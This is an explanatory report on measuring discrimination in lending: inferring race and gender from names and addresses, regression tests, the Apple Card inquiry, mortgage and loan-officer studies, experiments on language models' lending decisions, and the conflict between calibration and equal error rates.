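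$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(r \mid g)/P(r)}{\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(k \mid g)/P(k)}$$

Here *P*(*r* | *s*) is the group's share of people with that surname, *P*(*r* | *g*) is its share of the neighborhood and *P*(*r*) is its share of the country. The sum in the denominator covers all the groups and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take an invented applicant, Robin Ellery, and use made-up percentages throughout.

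| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Ellery | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of the neighborhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the country | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Surname share × neighborhood share ÷ country share | 0.30 | 1.75 | 0.018 |
| Estimated probability | 14.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% |

Ellery is more likely to be White based on surname alone. But the Black share of the neighborhood is five times the national share and the White share is half the national share, so the address outweighs the surname. If Ellery lived in a neighborhood that was 90% White, 4% Black and 6% other, the estimated probability that Ellery is Black would be about 11%.

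The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also treats applicants as typical of their neighbors, which may be wrong for a lender that attracts mainly the richer or poorer residents. Despite these weaknesses, US regulators have used BISG in fair-lending work. Kumar and colleagues describe the CFPB using it in enforcement actions to gather evidence of disparate impact.

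### Inferring gender from first names

Auditors estimate gender from first names rather than addresses, because women and men mostly live in the same neighborhoods. The US Social Security Administration publishes counts of babies by name, sex and year of birth. If 80% of the people named Robin in those counts are female, an auditor gives an applicant named Robin an 80% probability of being a woman.

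The gender a first name suggests can depend heavily on year of birth. Leslie was mostly a boy's name in the United States in the early 20th century and later became mostly a girl's name. Country matters too, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. Counts of American babies' names are therefore less reliable for immigrants. They also record sex at birth, so the method mislabels some transgender applicants.

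### How wrong labels change the gap

Random labeling errors can shrink a gap enough to change a test result. Suppose an auditor mislabels 20% of the women and 20% of the men who applied to the invented lender. The group labeled "women" then contains 800 women and 200 men, and its approval rate is 64% instead of 60%. The rate for the group labeled "men" is 76% instead of 80%. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the lender now passes the four-fifths benchmark.

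Errors related to approval can make the measured gap larger than the true one. Suppose instead that the auditor labels every man correctly but mistakes 100 women for men, and that the lender approved all 100. The measured approval rate would be 56% for women (500 of 900) and 82% for men (900 of 1,100), and the ratio would drop to 0.68. A similar error is plausible with BISG, which tends to label Black residents of mostly White neighborhoods as White. If those residents are better off and lenders approve them more often, the people still labeled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole.

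Auditors also have to decide how to use the probabilities. They can give each person the most likely label, which would classify Robin Ellery as a woman, or they can use the probabilities as weights, so that Ellery counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man.

Suppose half of the 2,000 applicants have names like Robin, for which 80% of the people with the name are women, and the other half have names for which 20% are women. The lender approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. An auditor can see these percentages but not any applicant's gender.

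| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from single most likely labels | 64.0% | 76.0% | 12.0 points |
| Estimate from probability weights | 66.4% | 73.6% | 7.2 points |
| Truth, if approval varies with gender but not with the kind of name | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 points |
| Truth, if approval varies with the kind of name but not with gender | 66.4% | 73.6% | 7.2 points |

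If approval varies with gender itself, both estimates are too small, and the weighted one is further off. An auditor confident of this could correct the estimate. The two kinds of name differ by 60 percentage points in their share of women and by 12 points in approval, so the true gap would be 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. If approval instead varies only with the kind of name, the weighted estimate is correct and the one from single labels is too large.

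For gender, the 20-point case seems closer to reality, since a first name probably has little connection with approval beyond what it indicates about gender. This is less clear for BISG, because residents of a poor neighborhood may have low approval rates whatever their race, and some of the difference would then be related to the address itself.

The main analysis by Coots and colleagues used probability weights for gender and for race, which the platform had inferred with BISG. They got broadly the same results when they used single most likely labels instead. The weighting is therefore less likely to have created the gaps they found, but the size of the gaps remains uncertain because both methods can understate them. The researchers also cite recent work suggesting that inferred labels may make racial disparities look much smaller than they are.

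### Different causes of the same gap

Even with perfect labels, a raw gap shows only that outcomes were unequal. The invented lender has a ratio of 0.75 because more of the women who applied were high-risk, and its predictions were accurate for both groups. A second invented lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In each group, 300 applicants have a 4% risk of default, 500 have an 8% risk and 200 have a 20% risk. The lender approves every man at the two lower levels, but a loan officer turns away 200 of the women at the 8% level. Like the first lender, it approves 600 women and 800 men, so its ratio is also 0.75.

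The standardized mean difference is 0.30 at the first lender and zero at the second, so an auditor could see that the second lender's gap arose after the model scored the applicants. But if women's scores are worse on average, this measure can't show whether the women are more likely to default or the model overestimates their risk.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. If the women who apply are less likely to default than the men, a lender could approve 80% of each group by holding women to a stricter cutoff. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) criticize fair-lending practice for focusing on gaps in approval and interest rates and overlooking other disparities that affect access to credit.

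To get closer to the cause, researchers compare applicants with similar risk factors, but the gap they find depends heavily on which factors their data include. García and Garriga, whose public data lack credit scores, still found a gap of 7.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants after controls. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data that included credit scores and found racial gaps of only 1 to 2 points.

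## Whether applicants with the same risk factors are treated the same

The regression test is the usual way to check whether a lender treats similar applicants alike. It compares the lender's decisions on people from different groups who have the same recorded risk factors, such as income and credit score. The estimates of racial gaps after controls at the end of the previous section come from this test. A gap that remains may be due to disparate treatment, or the researcher may have used different risk factors than the lender did.

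### The regression test

In its simplest form, the test fits this equation to a lender's records:

$$D = a + bW + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_kx_k + e$$

*D* is 1 if the lender denied the application and 0 if the lender approved it. *W* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, each *x* is a risk factor, and *e* covers everything else that affected the decision. The researcher wants to know *b*, the difference in denial rates between women and men with the same risk factors. If *b* is 0.02, the lender's denial rate was 2 percentage points higher for women than for comparable men.

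The test can distinguish between the two invented lenders from the previous section, one that applied a single cutoff to everyone and one whose loan officer turned away 200 of the 500 women at the 8% risk level.

| Women's denial rate minus men's | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 points | 20 points |
| Applicants with a 4% risk | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants with an 8% risk | 0 | 40 points |
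| Applicants with a 20% risk | 0 | 0 |
| After controlling for risk level (*b*) | 0 | 20 points |

### Missing risk factors

In this example the researcher knows exactly what the lender knew about risk. Real lenders usually know more, and a missing factor distorts the result whenever it differs between the groups:

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{effect of the missing factor} \times \text{difference between the groups in that factor}$$

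Suppose a lender checks applicants' savings, which the researcher can't see, and having little saved raises the chance of denial by 30 percentage points. Among applicants who otherwise look the same, 25% of women and 15% of men have little saved. The regression will show women being denied 0.30 × 10 = 3 points more often than men, even if the lender ignores gender. The missing data can also hide discrimination. If 15% of women and 25% of men had little saved, and the lender did discriminate against women by 3 points, the regression would show no gap.

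Bhutta and colleagues show how large this error can be. US mortgage lenders run most applications through automated underwriting software from government-backed mortgage programs, which recommends whether to approve the loan. The software can't use race or neighborhood, but it recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than for White applicants with the same credit score, income, debts and other recorded factors. This gap must come from inputs the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves, rather than from different treatment by race.

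### Controls that hide unequal treatment

Adding controls can hide unequal treatment if that treatment affected the controls. Suppose a woman and a man each earn $6,000 a month and pay $2,400 a month on debts, or 40% of income. A loan officer helps the man document all of his income but records only $4,500 of the woman's, so her recorded debt-to-income ratio is 53%. The lender denies everyone above 50%. A regression that controls for the recorded ratio compares her with men who are also at 53%, whom the lender also denied, and shows no gap.

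Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that their controls could hide this kind of treatment. They checked by comparing the income borrowers reported in a survey with the income lenders had recorded. Minority borrowers were no more likely than White borrowers to report a higher figure than the lender had. This is reassuring, but the survey covered only people who got a mortgage, so the check would miss applicants who were denied because a lender had understated their income.

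A control can also hide disparate impact. If a lender denies all part-time workers, and more women than men work part time, controlling for part-time work will make the gender gap disappear. But if part-time work does not predict default, the rule excludes more women than men for no good reason. A test for disparate treatment should therefore control for everything the lender considered, while a test for disparate impact should control only for factors that serve a legitimate business need.

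### Why a gender-blind model always passes

A gender-blind model calculates its decision from a set of inputs that does not include gender. If *f* is the model's formula and *x* is an applicant's full set of inputs, then

$$\text{women's denial rate at } x - \text{men's denial rate at } x = f(x) - f(x) = 0$$

Any formula that ignores gender gives the same score to women and men with identical inputs, even if it penalizes people for shopping at women's clothing stores. If a researcher controls for every input, including where people shop, the test compares women and men who shop at the same places and finds no difference in their scores. This result confirms that the model ignores gender, which was already known. It does not show whether the inputs are fair to women or predict default equally well for both groups.

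The researcher must also control for the inputs in the right form. The first invented lender denies everyone above a 10% risk and no one below it. If the researcher assumes instead that each extra point of risk raises the chance of denial by the same amount, the regression shows a gap of 6.8 percentage points against women. The gap arises because the regression fits a straight line to a decision that jumps at the cutoff, and it disappears once the regression has a separate term for each risk level.

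The test is more useful when people can overrule the model. Bhutta and colleagues found that when the software recommended approval, mortgage lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants than comparable White applicants. When it did not, lenders were more likely to approve the White applicants anyway.

### The Apple Card

The best-known dispute over gender and a credit algorithm depended on a regression test. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank made the credit decisions. On November 7 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A co-founder of Apple then said he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days the bank raised both women's limits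 to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services ran regressions on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no violation of fair lending law, through either disparate treatment or disparate impact.

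The department attributed the complaints to differences between spouses' credit files. Many couples believed that sharing bank accounts and property entitled them to the same terms, but lenders score each person separately. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The Apple Card also did not allow authorized users, who can spend on someone else's account. A spouse who would normally have joined the other's account had to apply alone, which made the differences visible.

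The objections above apply to this finding. The bank's model did not use sex, so a regression that controlled for all of the model's inputs would have found no gap, regardless of how the card's rules affected women. The department did not publish its list of controls, the size of any remaining gap, or the overall approval rates and average limits for women and men. It also didn't explain how it identified applicants' sex, which card issuers generally may not ask about. Similar outcomes for women and men with similar records are good evidence against disparate treatment but weaker evidence against disparate impact, which depends on how the rules affect women as a whole and whether each rule is justified.

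Differences between spouses' credit files can also have gendered causes. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, he builds a longer credit record from a debt they both repay. A test that controls for credit history counts the resulting gap as an ordinary difference in risk. The department made a similar point about credit scoring in general. It wrote that even lawful scoring "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality" and called for stronger laws.

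The department did criticize how the companies had handled customers. The bank could explain each decision when the regulator asked, but its customer service staff could not explain the one in the entrepreneur's case. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal a limit, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they deny credit, but not when they approve it with a low limit.

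### Racial gaps in mortgage denials

Researchers have used the regression test most often on US mortgages, mainly to study race. In the benchmark study, Munnell and colleagues (1996) collected details from credit reports and lenders' worksheets for applications from the early 1990s. They found that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar records, according to Bhutta and colleagues.

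For decades afterward, the public mortgage data lacked most of the factors that lenders rely on. In 2018, regulators began collecting credit scores, debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and the underwriting software's recommendations. Bhutta and colleagues analyzed nearly 9 million applications from the confidential 2018 and 2019 data. The unexplained gap shrank as they added controls.

| Denial rate compared with White applicants | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
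|---|---|---|
| No controls | +9.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Controlling for the software's recommendation | +4.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Also controlling for credit score, debts, income, lender and other factors | +2.0 points | +1.0 point |

They attribute the fall from about 8 points to 2 or less mainly to better compliance with fair lending laws, since both studies had detailed records of applicants' risk. They also argue that the remaining gap overstates disparate treatment. They measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied White applicants with a given record. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. This pattern would be expected if strict lenders demand more of something missing from the data, such as savings, and minority applicants have less of it on average.

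Loan performance supports this explanation. Among 48 lenders whose results the researchers could track, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers fall 60 days behind in the first year, even among borrowers with similar recorded risk. But the same pattern would appear if stricter lenders left more to the judgment of their staff, and staff judged minority applicants more harshly. The evidence on missing factors is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software treated them almost the same as White applicants with similar records, yet lenders denied them 1 and 1.4 percentage points more often, respectively.

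Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Bhutta and colleagues also found that minority borrowers got worse service. For example, their loans were less likely to close on time. If loan officers give some applicants less help with the paperwork, an "incomplete application" may result from unequal treatment. Other checks gave little sign of bias. The gaps were no smaller at online lenders, where applicants don't meet a loan officer, and no larger where a few lenders dominated the market.

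Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace reached a less favorable conclusion. They compared interest rates on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that protect lenders against default. The guarantee fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. Two loans with the same score and ratio therefore have the same credit cost for the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must have another cause. This comparison avoids much of the missing-factor problem.

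*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of its working paper, reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $158 in the first year on a $200,000 loan. At online lenders the difference was 5.3 basis points. Using newer data, Bhutta and colleagues found gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers.

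The larger dispute is over denials. Bhutta and colleagues report that the published version of the Bartlett study (2022) estimates a denial gap of 7 to 10 percentage points, and object that it does not control for applicants' credit scores. Black applicants' scores were over 40 points lower on average, so omitting credit scores could produce a large gap without any disparate treatment. When Bhutta and colleagues used only information available before 2018, their controls also explained little of the gap in their own data.

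Bartlett and colleagues defend the higher estimate by arguing that a lender with a guarantee has no financial reason to turn down a loan that qualifies for it. Bhutta and colleagues reply that lenders worry about lawsuits and about having to take back loans that go bad. But they concede that standards stricter than the software's may not be "entirely justified" when the government carries most of the risk, and that such standards could have a disparate impact. The studies disagree partly about data and partly about what counts as discrimination. On disparate treatment alone, the estimate of 1 to 2 points is more convincing because it controls for credit scores.

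It is less clear whether automation helps. According to the 2019 summary, lenders that met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* lists the 2022 version among studies that found no reduction in racial discrimination at algorithmic lenders.

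### Experiments with loan officers

An experiment can avoid the problem of choosing controls. If different loan officers see the same application, sometimes from a woman and sometimes from a man, the application's other contents can't explain a difference in their decisions. Researchers who study hiring do this with made-up résumés. This is harder with loans because banks check each applicant's identity.

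In *Bad Taste* (2020), Montoya, Parrado and colleagues recruited 404 people aged 25 to 35 in Chile to request loans by email. The women and men were similar in education, income, employment and credit history. The researchers randomly assigned each person four loan requests, for amounts from $1,500 to $13,500, and told them which loan officers to email. Participants copied a standard text and could not negotiate. They sent about 1,300 requests to officers at nine banks.

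Officers answered women and men about equally often, but approved women's requests 6.4 percentage points less often, which is the 18% relative difference mentioned earlier. This gap was as large as the one between borrowers in the fourth and seventh tenths of the income distribution. About a fifth of the assigned requests were never sent, and the share differed slightly between women and men. Allowing for that difference, the researchers put the gap between 5.7 and 7.9 points.

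The researchers also ran regressions on the Chilean banking regulator's records from 2013 to 2016, controlling for age, income, debt history, credit score and other factors. The results varied with the method, but the gender gap in approvals was close to zero. It was also close to zero among applicants of the same ages who had asked for similar amounts. A regulator relying on those records would probably have cleared the banks of gender discrimination.

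The records and the experiment conflict, and one possible explanation is that women who apply on their own initiative are stronger applicants in ways the records don't show, which could offset unequal treatment. The conflict may also arise because the experiment was unusual. Most participants were new to the bank they wrote to, and some had joined to campaign against gender discrimination, although the standard text left them little room to influence the result. Gender was not randomly assigned, so the women and men could still have differed in some way that mattered to the officers. Even so, the experiment is the better evidence on how officers treat similar applicants.

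The researchers also examined why officers treated women differently. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, in which a lender uses gender to estimate risk, from taste-based discrimination, in which the lender simply prefers one group. Before the requests went out, the researchers surveyed the officers about which clients they preferred. Officers who preferred men approved women 54% less often than men, while the others showed no gap.

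The researchers had told a randomly chosen half of the officers that women in Chile repay better than men. If officers had been denying women out of a mistaken belief about risk, the information should have narrowed the gap. The 2020 version reports that discrimination increased among officers who preferred men. The published version, *Bad Taste* (Montoya, Parrado and colleagues, 2026), reports that biased officers changed their beliefs but discriminated as much as before.

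In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) tested 334 employees of a large bank in Turkey, using 100 small-business loan applications the bank had received in earlier years. They randomly gave each application a woman's or a man's name and removed other signs of the applicant's gender. The employees reviewed the applications on forms like those they used at work, and earned points toward prizes for good decisions. Because the same application appeared under both women's and men's names, the comparison needed no controls for risk.

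The employees rejected women and men at almost the same rate, though the data were consistent with anything from 5.5 percentage points fewer rejections for women to 4 points more. But when they approved a loan, they were about 6 percentage points, or 26%, more likely to require a guarantor if the name was a woman's. A guarantor must repay if the borrower does not, much like the co-signers US lenders demanded of women before 1974.

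Brock and De Haas knew how the real loans had turned out. For repaid loans, the employees asked for a guarantor in about 20% of cases when the application carried a man's name and 30% when it carried a woman's. There was no gender gap for loans that had gone bad or applications that the bank had originally declined. In effect, the employees recognized good applications and relaxed the requirement for men but not for women. The gap was larger in male-dominated industries, at 15 percentage points.

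Among the Turkish employees, the younger and less experienced were more likely to treat women differently, as were those who more readily associated men with careers in a timed word-sorting test. The employee's own gender made little difference, but in Chile most of the gap came from male officers who preferred male clients. The Turkish employees knew that they were taking part in an exercise and that no one would receive the money, so they may behave differently at work.

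### An approval threshold in Peru

The Peruvian bank that automatically approved applicants above a set score provided a test with real loans. In 2012 and 2013, it scored small-business owners using a questionnaire on personality, intelligence and honesty. The score also determined the size of the loan for applicants above the threshold, while loan officers had more say over the amount for those below it.

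*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* compares people who score just below a threshold with people who score just above it. The two groups are much alike, so if the gap between women and men changes sharply at the threshold, the likely cause is the change in who decides.

| | Below the threshold (loan officer) | Above the threshold (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers from the bank | About 80% for women and men | Nearly everyone |
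| Took out a loan from any lender within six months | Women 18 points below men | No significant gap |
| Size of new loans | Women's 61% smaller | No significant gap |

The likely explanation is that loan officers offered women less money and more women turned the offers down. The researchers did not see the terms of the rejected offers, so they could not confirm this. Higher risk does not appear to explain the difference, since women defaulted less than men on both sides of the threshold and default did not rise when approval was automatic.

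The comparison of who took out a loan used only 279 applicants, and the change in the gender gap at the threshold was only marginally significant. Women also had lower sales than men and were more likely to work in commerce, so the estimated gap below the threshold still depends on controls for such differences. The bank was new to small-business lending, and its loan officers probably had little experience with it. The researchers found no such gap before the pilot, when these businesses borrowed from other lenders.

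In Turkey and Peru, the differences in treatment were in whether lenders demanded a guarantor and apparently in the size of the loan. A count of approvals and denials would have shown equal treatment. Most of the regressions on US mortgages measure only denials, so they could miss differences like these.

### Experiments on large language models

Researchers have begun running the same kind of experiment on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is much easier than testing loan officers because a researcher can submit thousands of applications, change one detail and resubmit them. None of the banks in the 2025 European workshops used generative AI to score applicants, so the experiments mostly show what could go wrong if lenders did.

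Bowen and colleagues drew attention to the problem in a study that their university summarized in *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024). They turned 1,000 real US mortgage applications into 6,000 test versions, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gap was largest for risky applications.

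Approval results varied widely among models, even those from the same company. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the most bias and a 2023 version of GPT-4 showed almost none. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions almost entirely removed the gap. But the experiment explicitly stated each applicant's race, which a lender's own system would normally not do.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models recommended interest rates for applicants described as Black or White. In one comparison with short descriptions, the stated race changed the recommendation in 51% of cases. The differences were generally smaller when the description included facts such as the loan amount and the loan-to-value ratio.

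There is less evidence on gender. *MASCA* (2025) describes a credit assessment system that uses several language models. When its developers changed the applicant's gender from male to female, 14 of 115 decisions changed, and the share of correct decisions fell from 65% to 58%. Those figures imply that 11 decisions went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right.

The developers saw this as gender bias, but removing gender altogether lowered accuracy further, to 51%. This suggests the system was sensitive to any change in the description. To separate gender bias from this instability, an experimenter would need to count how many decisions change when the same application is run twice, or when an irrelevant detail changes.

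Experiments from 2026 that signal race or gender only through names have found much less unequal treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who preregistered their analysis plan and tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' names did.

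*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, preliminary draft) also found no gap in approvals when Google's Gemma 3 model was given 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a name common among Black or White Americans. But the model's internal calculations did differ between the two versions, and the researchers could reverse many of its decisions by amplifying that difference. They could also create a gap by rewording the instructions or retraining a small part of the model. A lender whose model passed such a test would therefore need to repeat it after changing the model or its instructions.

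The largest recent experiment varied neighborhoods instead of names. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They submitted two versions of each application to four small, freely available models, one with the actual neighborhood and one with the same applicant finances but a mostly White neighborhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. They tested each of the three racial groups separately in each of five states, which gave 15 comparisons per model.

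| Model | Comparisons with significantly more denials for minority neighborhoods | Comparisons with significantly more reasons given per denial |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications in mostly White neighborhoods. Mistral-7B made nearly the same decisions for minority and White neighborhoods, but when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighborhood. In a real denial, the applicant would learn from those reasons what to fix before applying again.

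The gaps partly reflect the study's design. The researchers gave the models the percentage of minority residents in each neighborhood, which the government-backed underwriting software described above may not consider. They also used only applications that a lender had already denied, so the figures don't apply to typical applicants. Still, the results show that the gap can depend on whether a model is given different names or different neighborhoods. Tripathy and Buckmann report that their main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B, so the same model showed no gap between names but the largest gap between neighborhoods.

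Instructions to be fair were also less reliable than in the 2024 study. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, including one that told the models to ignore the neighborhood's racial makeup. None consistently reduced the gaps, and some made them larger. A lender could avoid this problem by leaving the neighborhood's racial makeup out of the application.

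## Whether the same score means the same risk, and why equal error rates can conflict with it

A gender-blind model gives the same score to a woman and a man with identical records, but the two may not be equally likely to default. If women with a given score default less often than men with that score, the model overstates women's risk. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the scores with whether borrowers later defaulted, because the lender's decisions alone would not reveal it.

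### Calibration

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their group. For women and men, this means that at every score *s*,

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{score} = s, \text{woman}) = P(\text{default} \mid \text{score} = s, \text{man})$$

To test for calibration, a researcher sorts borrowers into narrow bands of scores and compares men's and women's default rates within each band. Suppose 12% of the men but only 9% of the women default in a band with a predicted risk of 12%. A lender with a 10% cutoff would deny everyone in the band, although the women would have been profitable on average. A lender that approved everyone in the band but set interest rates by score would overcharge the women.

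Small gaps in default rates can arise by chance. If a score band contains 500 women and 500 men and about 10% of them default, sampling error could produce a gap of up to 3.7 percentage points. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) therefore offers formal statistical tests of whether a scoring model is fair to people who share a trait such as gender, and a way to identify the variables responsible if it is not.

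### Equal error rates

A lender can make two kinds of mistake: denying someone who would repay, and approving someone who will default. Error rates are equal if each mistake is as common for women as for men:

$$P(\text{denied} \mid \text{would repay}, \text{woman}) = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{would repay}, \text{man})$$

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would default}, \text{woman}) = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would default}, \text{man})$$

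The invented lender's score is calibrated because women and men at each score level default at exactly the predicted rate, but its error rates are far from equal. The lender denies the 400 women and 200 men with a 20% risk of default, although 320 of those women and 160 of those men would have repaid.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, 4% risk | 384 | 288 |
| Would repay, 8% risk | 184 | 460 |
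| Would repay, 20% risk (denied) | 320 | 160 |
| Would repay, total | 888 | 908 |
| Share of repayers denied | 320 / 888 = 36.0% | 160 / 908 = 17.6% |
| Would default, total | 112 | 92 |
| Share of defaulters approved | 32 / 112 = 28.6% | 52 / 92 = 56.5% |

Among applicants who would repay, women are twice as likely as men to be denied, and among those who would default, men are twice as likely as women to get a loan. But the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone, and its predicted default rates are accurate for both groups. The gap arises because a larger share of the women have a predicted default risk of 20%, and the lender denies everyone at that level, including the four in five who would have repaid.

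The same score would give different error rates at another cutoff. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that a test of this kind assesses the model together with the lender's decision rule, so moving the cutoff alone can make a model look more or less fair. At a 5% cutoff, the invented lender would deny 56.8% of the women and 68.3% of the men who would repay, which reverses the gap. At a 25% cutoff, it would deny no one, and the error rates would be equal.

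Researchers can compare average scores instead of decisions, which doesn't require a cutoff. A score is balanced if women and men who later repay have the same average score as each other, and women and men who later default also have the same average score as each other. The invented score is not balanced, because among people who would repay, the average predicted risk is 10.6% for women and 8.8% for men.

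### Why a score usually cannot meet both standards

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated score cannot also be balanced, except in two special cases. The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *x* the average predicted risk among its members who repay, and *y* the average among those who default. If the predictions are calibrated, so that people with a predicted risk of 8% do default 8% of the time, then the group's average predicted risk must equal its default rate:

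$$py + (1-p)x = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same for women and men, which makes the left-hand side the same for both. The right-hand side is the odds of default, which differ whenever women and men default at different rates. In that case, a score can't meet both standards.

One exception is when the two groups have the same default rate. The other is perfect prediction, where every repayer has a predicted risk of 0 and every defaulter has a predicted risk of 1. Both *x* and 1 − *y* are then zero, so the equation holds for any value of *p*. No credit model comes close to perfect prediction, since people default partly because of events that no one could predict from any record, such as an illness after the loan is made.

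Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It uses the share of denied applicants who would have defaulted, called the predictive value, *v*. Let *c* be the share of a group's defaulters whom the lender denies and *w* the share of its repayers whom the lender wrongly denies. Out of *N* applicants, the lender denies *Npc* defaulters and *N*(1 − *p*)*w* repayers. By the definition of *v*, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* denied repayers for every denied defaulter, so

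$$(1-p)w = pc\,\frac{1-v}{v} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times c$$

For the invented lender, *v* is 20% for both groups, which makes the middle term 4. The equation gives the error rates in the table:

$$\text{women: } \frac{112}{888} \times 4 \times \frac{80}{112} = 36.0\%, \qquad \text{men: } \frac{92}{908} \times 4 \times \frac{40}{92} = 17.6\%$$

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, *w* has to differ. The lender can't simultaneously deny women and men with equal accuracy, catch the same share of defaulters in each group and wrongly deny the same share of repayers. The exceptions are again equal default rates and perfect prediction, where *v* is 1 and *w* is zero for both groups.

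A calibrated score can still have unequal predictive value for women and men. If a lender denies people at several levels of risk, the denied women may be riskier on average than the denied men. Error rates could then be equal at one cutoff, but only by coincidence.

When two groups default at the same rate, a score can mean the same risk in both and also produce equal error rates, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a score correctly gives every man a 10% risk, half the women a 5% risk, and the other half a 15% risk. Both groups default at 10%. A lender that denies applicants with a risk above 12% would deny none of the men but 47% of the women who would repay, because the score distinguishes levels of risk among women but not among men.

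The size of the conflict depends on the difference in default rates. In the Urban Institute's study of US mortgages from 2008 to 2010, 9.6% of women and 9.7% of men defaulted. With equal *v* and *c*, a lender that wrongly denied 20% of the women who would repay would wrongly deny 20.2% of the men who would repay. A lender in this market could therefore come close to meeting both standards for gender. Where women default much less than men, as on the Lithuanian platform, the conflict is larger and would tend to disadvantage men who would repay.

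### Evidence on gender

Liu and Liang tested whether the same credit score means the same default risk for women and men among US subprime borrowers, who have low scores or weak credit records. Bennett (2025) summarizes the results for the researchers' university in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*. Women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's after controls for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk factors. Among borrowers with the same score, women generally defaulted as often as men or less often. Liu and Liang conclude that the scores unfairly penalize creditworthy women.

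The gap of 6 to 8 points is weak evidence for that conclusion. US credit scores do not use gender as an input, so full controls for the credit record would have removed the gap, as they did in the Federal Reserve note on single adults. A remaining gap means the controls left out some input to the formula that differs between women and men.

Suppose a woman and a man each owe $2,000 on a credit card, but her limit is $2,500 and his is $5,000. She uses 80% of her limit and he uses 40% of his, so her score is lower. A regression that controls for the amount owed but not for the limit would show an unexplained penalty for being a woman. Her lower limit might well be unfair, but the gap in scores can't show whether the formula overstates her risk. If women and men who use 80% of their limits default equally often, her lower score is accurate.

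Comparing default rates at the same score is more informative because it tests calibration directly. The score was calibrated where women defaulted as often as men, and overstated women's risk where they defaulted less. Bennett doesn't report how large the difference was, so it is hard to judge how much women lost. On a scale where 40 points double the odds of default, an error of 7 points would make a 10% risk look like 11%. Liu argues that even a gap this small can raise interest rates and lower credit limits, and that the cost adds up over repeated borrowing.

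The selective labels problem could also explain part of the result, if subprime lenders were stricter with women than with men who had the same score.

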